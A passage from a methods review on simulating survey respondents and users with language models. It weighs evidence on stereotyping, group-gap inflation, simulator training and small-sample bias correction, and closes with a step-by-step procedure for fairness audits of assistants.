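| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% |
| Demographics, with training | 62.2% |
| Survey answers and interview, with training | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

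Simulating people from their demographics was barely better than giving everyone the same answer. Combining survey and interview data closed about two thirds of the gap between that level and the consistency of people's own answers.

Park and colleagues also measured eight known distortions and calculated how much of each the richer information removed. For example, the average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.26 among participants, 0.57 in demographic simulation, and 0.38 with surveys and interviews. The richer prompt removed 0.19 of the 0.31 excess, or about 60%. The median reduction across all eight distortions was 53.5%. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. The exception was behaviour in economic games, where simulated people stayed too close to the choice that earned them the most money, however much background information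 the prompt included.

To measure individual stereotyping, the study treated each person's demographic simulation as the stereotype, then checked whether other simulations agreed more often with the stereotype or with the person. Suppose the stereotype of an older conservative man opposes legal marijuana, but the man supports it. A simulation that has him oppose it agrees with the stereotype. Simulations built from a self-written paragraph agreed with the stereotype 15.6 percentage points more often than with the person. Simulations built from surveys and interviews narrowly reversed this, agreeing with the person 3.6 points more often.

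Accuracy also became more equal between some groups. The gap between the political groups that were easiest and hardest to predict fell from 7.9 points with demographics to 5.2 with surveys and interviews, the same as the gap in people's own consistency. The gender gap was at most 0.8 points with any prompt. The racial gap grew from 1.8 points with demographics to 3.6 with the interview alone.

A simulator can be equally accurate for two groups and still produce a false difference between them, so equal accuracy is not enough for a fairness audit. Suppose half the people in each group would say yes, and the simulator is right about 75% of the people in each. If its errors in one group all turn a no into a yes, and its errors in the other all turn a yes into a no, the simulated shares of yes answers are 75% and 25%, a difference of 50 points where none exists. In the five experiments described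 earlier, richer information about each person did little to reduce the number of false differences between groups.

The richer simulations also require some of the recruitment that simulation was supposed to avoid. Paying the 1,052 participants $60 each cost about $63,000, although a developer can reuse their interviews for many tests. Shorter interviews may be nearly as good, since randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

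### Evidence that richer descriptions miss the individual

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reach a much less favourable conclusion about detailed descriptions. They split each answer into two parts:

answer = average answer to that question + the person's deviation from the average

A simulator can score well by matching the average human answer and ignoring the individual. In all four datasets examined, predicting the average human answer for everyone was 1.1 to 2.9 points more accurate than the simulation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

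In 18 studies simulated with GPT-4.1, the simulated deviations explained 0.10% of the variation in people's deviations when the model was given no description of the person, 2.19% when it was given demographics and 4.44% when it was given a full record of earlier surveys. People's inconsistency can't account for these low figures, because in another dataset, where participants answered the same questions twice, 61.2% of the variation was stable. Most of this stable variation was in how each person responds to particular questions, and the simulation recovered about a tenth of it.

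This seems hard to reconcile with simulations that beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. One likely reason is how closely the available information relates to the question. In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten, and the surveys supplied answers on related topics. Ahn and colleagues found a similar pattern. The question-specific part of their simulation explained 13.4% of the variation in deviations on questions about which policies people supported, but 0.4% on other questions. Park and colleagues also used a newer model, and the two studies scored accuracy differently.

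A developer wants to know how someone will react to a reply that person hasn't seen. Predicting this is probably closer to the questions on which richer descriptions helped little, unless the interview covers how the person deals with confusing instructions or bad news.

Ahn and colleagues tested predictions of individuals, so their low percentages don't prove that simulated differences between groups are wrong. If group membership explains 2% of the variation among real people, a simulator that gets every group average right and knows nothing else would score only 2%. The analysis gives strong reason to doubt a simulated individual, but group comparisons need to be tested separately for accuracy.

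### Training the simulator on human data

With surveys and interviews, training raised the accuracy of the smaller model used by Park and colleagues from 69.0% to 75.2% (bottom rows of the accuracy table), and the trained model removed a median of 69.3% of the eight distortions. With demographics alone, the same training gave only 62.2% accuracy and removed 28% of the distortions. So a developer can't make up for a lack of detail about each person by training on many people's answers.

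A developer testing a new response has no answers to train on, so accuracy on new questions matters more. The evidence on that accuracy is mixed. According to *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a paper on improving survey simulators with small pilot studies, Kolluri and colleagues trained models on about 2.9 million answers from social science experiments. Their version of Qwen2.5-14B had 26% less prediction error than GPT-4o on unseen experiments.

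Ahn and colleagues tested how well two versions of that trained Qwen model distinguished individuals. One explained 7.57% of people's deviations in the studies used for training, but only 0.73% in new ones. The other explained 1.83% in new studies, about the same as GPT-4o-mini without that training (1.77%). Training may have taught the model how people answer in general, but not which people give which answers.

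Training a model on participants' earlier answers can make simulated individuals less accurate while making the simulated population look more realistic. In the 18 studies simulated with GPT-4.1, this training increased the typical spread of simulated answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of question-specific variation that the model explained fell from 4.31% to 1.71%. A developer who looked only at the spread would think that training had fixed the flattening.

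Conversation simulators can learn from chat logs instead of surveys. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared a model instructed to role-play a user with the same model trained on real users' messages to ChatGPT. They used each simulator to train a copy of the same small assistant, with language models scoring the conversations. Then 283 people worked on blog posts, stories or personal statements with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn for at least five turns.

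People preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the original assistant 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-played simulator to the original 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. In a direct comparison of the two trained assistants, people preferred the one trained with the learned simulator 57.3% of the time.

Personality descriptions such as "Be Impatient" made the role-played user more useful for training an assistant, but not as useful as the learned simulator. On a benchmark of real requests, the assistant trained with a basic role-played user beat the original assistant 55.4% of the time. This rose to 61.3% when the role-played user had a personality description and its conversations opened with a real user's message, and to 68.4% with the learned simulator. Using a larger model raised the learned simulator's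 figure to 75.0% but brought no clear gain for the role-played user.

These results are average preferences, which Suh and colleagues do not break down by demographic group. A learned simulator should imitate typical users best, because they supply most of the training messages. If older people write 2% of the messages in the log, the model gets few examples of how they write. If the log doesn't record age, the developer can simulate an older user only by adding a label, which may well bring the caricature back.

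### Correcting a simulated gap with a small human sample

All the remedies so far try to make the simulator better. Prediction-powered inference accepts that it is biased, and uses a small human sample to measure and subtract the bias. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give a plain derivation for averages. Applied to a group g, with predictions for many people and real outcomes for a few, it is:

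corrected average for g = average prediction for the many + average of (real outcome − prediction) for the few

The second term corrects for the estimated error in the predictions. If the simulator's predictions for older users are 16 points too low, the correction calculated from the human sample will be about +16 on average. The corrected gap between two groups is the difference between their corrected averages.

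In an invented example, a developer has profiles of many thousands of customers and estimates each person's chance of completing a bank-charge dispute. It then recruits 400 younger and 100 older customers to attempt the task, and estimates their chances too.

| Customers | Predicted, all profiles | Predicted, people tested | Actual, people tested | Correction | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
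| Younger | 81% | 80% | 78% | −2 | 79% |
| Older | 53% | 50% | 66% | +16 | 69% |
| Gap | 28 points | 30 points | 12 points | | 10 points |

The simulation alone gives a gap of 28 points, the tested people alone give 12, and the corrected estimate is 10. The corrected estimate is slightly lower than the one from the tested people because the older people who happened to take part were predicted to be a little less likely to succeed than older customers in general.

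This works only if the tested people and the larger set represent the same population. A thousand personas invented by a model wouldn't qualify, because their mix of incomes, skills and illnesses may not match that of real customers.

The human sample removes the bias by itself, so the simulator's only contribution is extra precision. For well-scaled predictions and a very large set of profiles, this depends on R², the share of the variation in real outcomes that the predictions explain:

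effective sample size = number of people tested / (1 − R²)

If the predictions explain 10% of the variation within each age group, the 100 older customers give about as much precision as 111 would without the predictions. The 95% margin of error on the gap shrinks from 10.1 points to 9.6.

R² here measures only how well the simulation predicts variation within a group. If the prompt gives only an age group, every older customer gets essentially the same prediction, so R² is zero and the simulation adds nothing. Even the full survey records in the analysis by Ahn and colleagues explained only 4.44% of people's deviations, which would make 100 people about as informative as 105.

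Tests on real surveys found similarly small gains. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used 100 human answers to correct simulated answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The method multiplies the simulated answers by a factor λ between 0 and 1, chosen from the human data to make the estimate as precise as possible. With λ = 0, it uses only the human answers, and with λ = 1, it uses the formula above.

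Estimates from demographic prompting alone were off by an average of 55.6%. The tuned correction reduced this error to 4.3%, most of which is probably ordinary sampling error from using 100 answers. It also raised the effective sample size by 4.0%. With λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell by 32.3%, so the untuned correction was less precise than ignoring the simulator. Krsteski and colleagues also found that, with a fixed number of human answers, a developer does best to use most of them for correction and few for training the simulator.

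They also report errors below 5% for subpopulations, but these are errors in the estimate for each group, not in the gap between groups. If two groups both have true success rates of 60%, relative errors of 5% in opposite directions create a false gap of 6 points.

Wei and Zhu come closer to testing differences between groups, because they used some of their 83 outcomes in regressions with demographic variables. Conventional statistical predictors increased the effective sample size for averages by about 7% to 12%, and language models increased it by less. Gains were generally smaller for the regression coefficients. A predictor can therefore improve the estimate of an average outcome but do little to improve the estimate of a demographic difference. Neither study corrected estimates of the effect of an assistant's response.

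Small groups gain least in practice, although the formula gives every group the same percentage gain. An R² of 10% has the same effect as adding 111 people to a group of 1,000 but only about three to a group of 30. The developer may also have few further profiles. With 30 blind users tested and only 60 more profiles, the gain from the untuned formula drops from 11% to about 5%. Thirty people are also too few to choose λ reliably or to show whether the simulator can predict the group's responses at all.

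Borrowing information from larger groups can make estimates for smaller groups less uncertain, but it can also introduce bias that is hard to see. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that one earlier method of this kind can give very precise but biased results for subgroups when its assumptions fail.

Recruiting the right mix of people helps far more. If the developer in the example tested 250 customers from each age group instead of 400 and 100, the margin of error would fall from 10.1 points to 7.8 without simulation or extra participants. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to plan such samples, including for groups of unequal size. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies the related problem of dividing human respondents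 among survey questions before the survey starts.

### Checks before using a simulator

None of these remedies is reliable enough to use without checking the result. Chen and colleagues turn their survey findings into a checklist, in which the essential check is to compare the simulator with a simple predictor that uses no language model. A logistic regression on the demographics correctly predicted 62.2% of the American answers, more than their lookup table did, so a developer should use the strongest simple predictor available for this comparison.

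The simplest estimate of differential impact is zero, which assumes that a response affects every group equally. A simulator is useful only if its estimates are more accurate than this baseline. One that often predicts differences where people show none, as demographic simulation did in the five experiments, will probably be no more accurate than the baseline.

The checklist also includes the stereotyping index, the inflation of gaps, the rate of choosing the wrong group as most extreme, and the rate of invented gaps. Because some wrong choices matter more than others, Chen and colleagues calculate the size of each error, which is the difference in real shares between the group the model picked and the group that is truly most extreme. If the model picks a group at 41% when the most extreme group is at 42%, the error is only one percentage point.

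Studies should also count unusable answers. When Llama-3.1-8B had to give probabilities for the cross-cultural questions, 85% of its outputs were invalid. If a model fails more often for some groups than others, discarding the invalid outputs could itself create a gap between those groups.

Testing with a second kind of simulator can reveal problems that the first one misses. Suh and colleagues trained one assistant with a basic role-played user and another with a learned simulator, then scored them from 0 to 100 in conversations with several simulators. With the role-played user, the first assistant scored 88.5 and the second 88.7. With the learned simulator, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. Human users also preferred the second assistant, so an audit with only the role-played user would have missed a real difference.

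If two simulators disagree about which group does worse, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may only share a stereotype.

### A procedure for an auditor

1. Before running any simulation, choose the outcome, the groups, the responses to compare, and the smallest difference that would change the decision. An auditor of the bank assistant might choose the percentage of users who complete a dispute, people under and over 65, two sets of instructions, and a differential impact of 20 points.

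2. Calculate how many real people a direct test would need. With success rates near 70%, detecting a 20-point differential impact 80% of the time takes about 165 people for each combination of group and response, or 660 in total. For 10 points it takes about 2,600. If the direct test is affordable and ethical, run it and skip the simulation.

3. Otherwise, build the simulated users from real people's accounts of how they use such products, and put any demographic facts in an interview format. Tell the simulator that the response was chosen at random, as Gui and Toubia recommend. Use at least two model families and, if chat logs are available, a simulator trained on them. Ma and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, actions, model identifiers and settings of each run, so that someone else can trace a strange result.

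4. Find an earlier experiment in which real users from each group received different versions of the assistant, and simulate it. Compare the simulated differences in effect with the real ones and with a guess of zero. Then calculate the inflation of gaps and the rates of wrong groups and invented gaps, using equally large human and simulated samples. Matching users' reactions to the current version alone is not enough, because Li and Ji found that realistic answers did not guarantee accurate effects.

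5. If a simulator does no better than zero, don't use its group comparisons, even to choose what to test. Its transcripts may still reveal ordinary faults, such as a missing deadline. If no earlier experiment exists, treat the simulator as untested.

6. Run the remaining simulators on the new responses with several wordings and answer orders. Flag differences that are large enough to matter and keep their direction across models and wordings. List the disagreements separately.

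7. Test the flagged comparisons on real people, along with a random selection of unflagged ones. Recruit roughly equal numbers from each group, and have people with the relevant disability test anything that depends on it.

8. Estimate each difference from the human results alone. If enough real profiles are available, calculate the corrected estimate with a tuned λ as well, and report both with their margins of error. If the group is too small for a useful estimate, report that the audit could not determine whether the assistant serves it worse.

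9. Repeat the checks in step 4 whenever the model behind the simulator changes. Park and colleagues found that GPT-4o, unlike the newer Claude Opus 5.5, hardly reduced the variety of answers in demographic simulation, so a correction or error rate measured on one model may not apply to its replacement.
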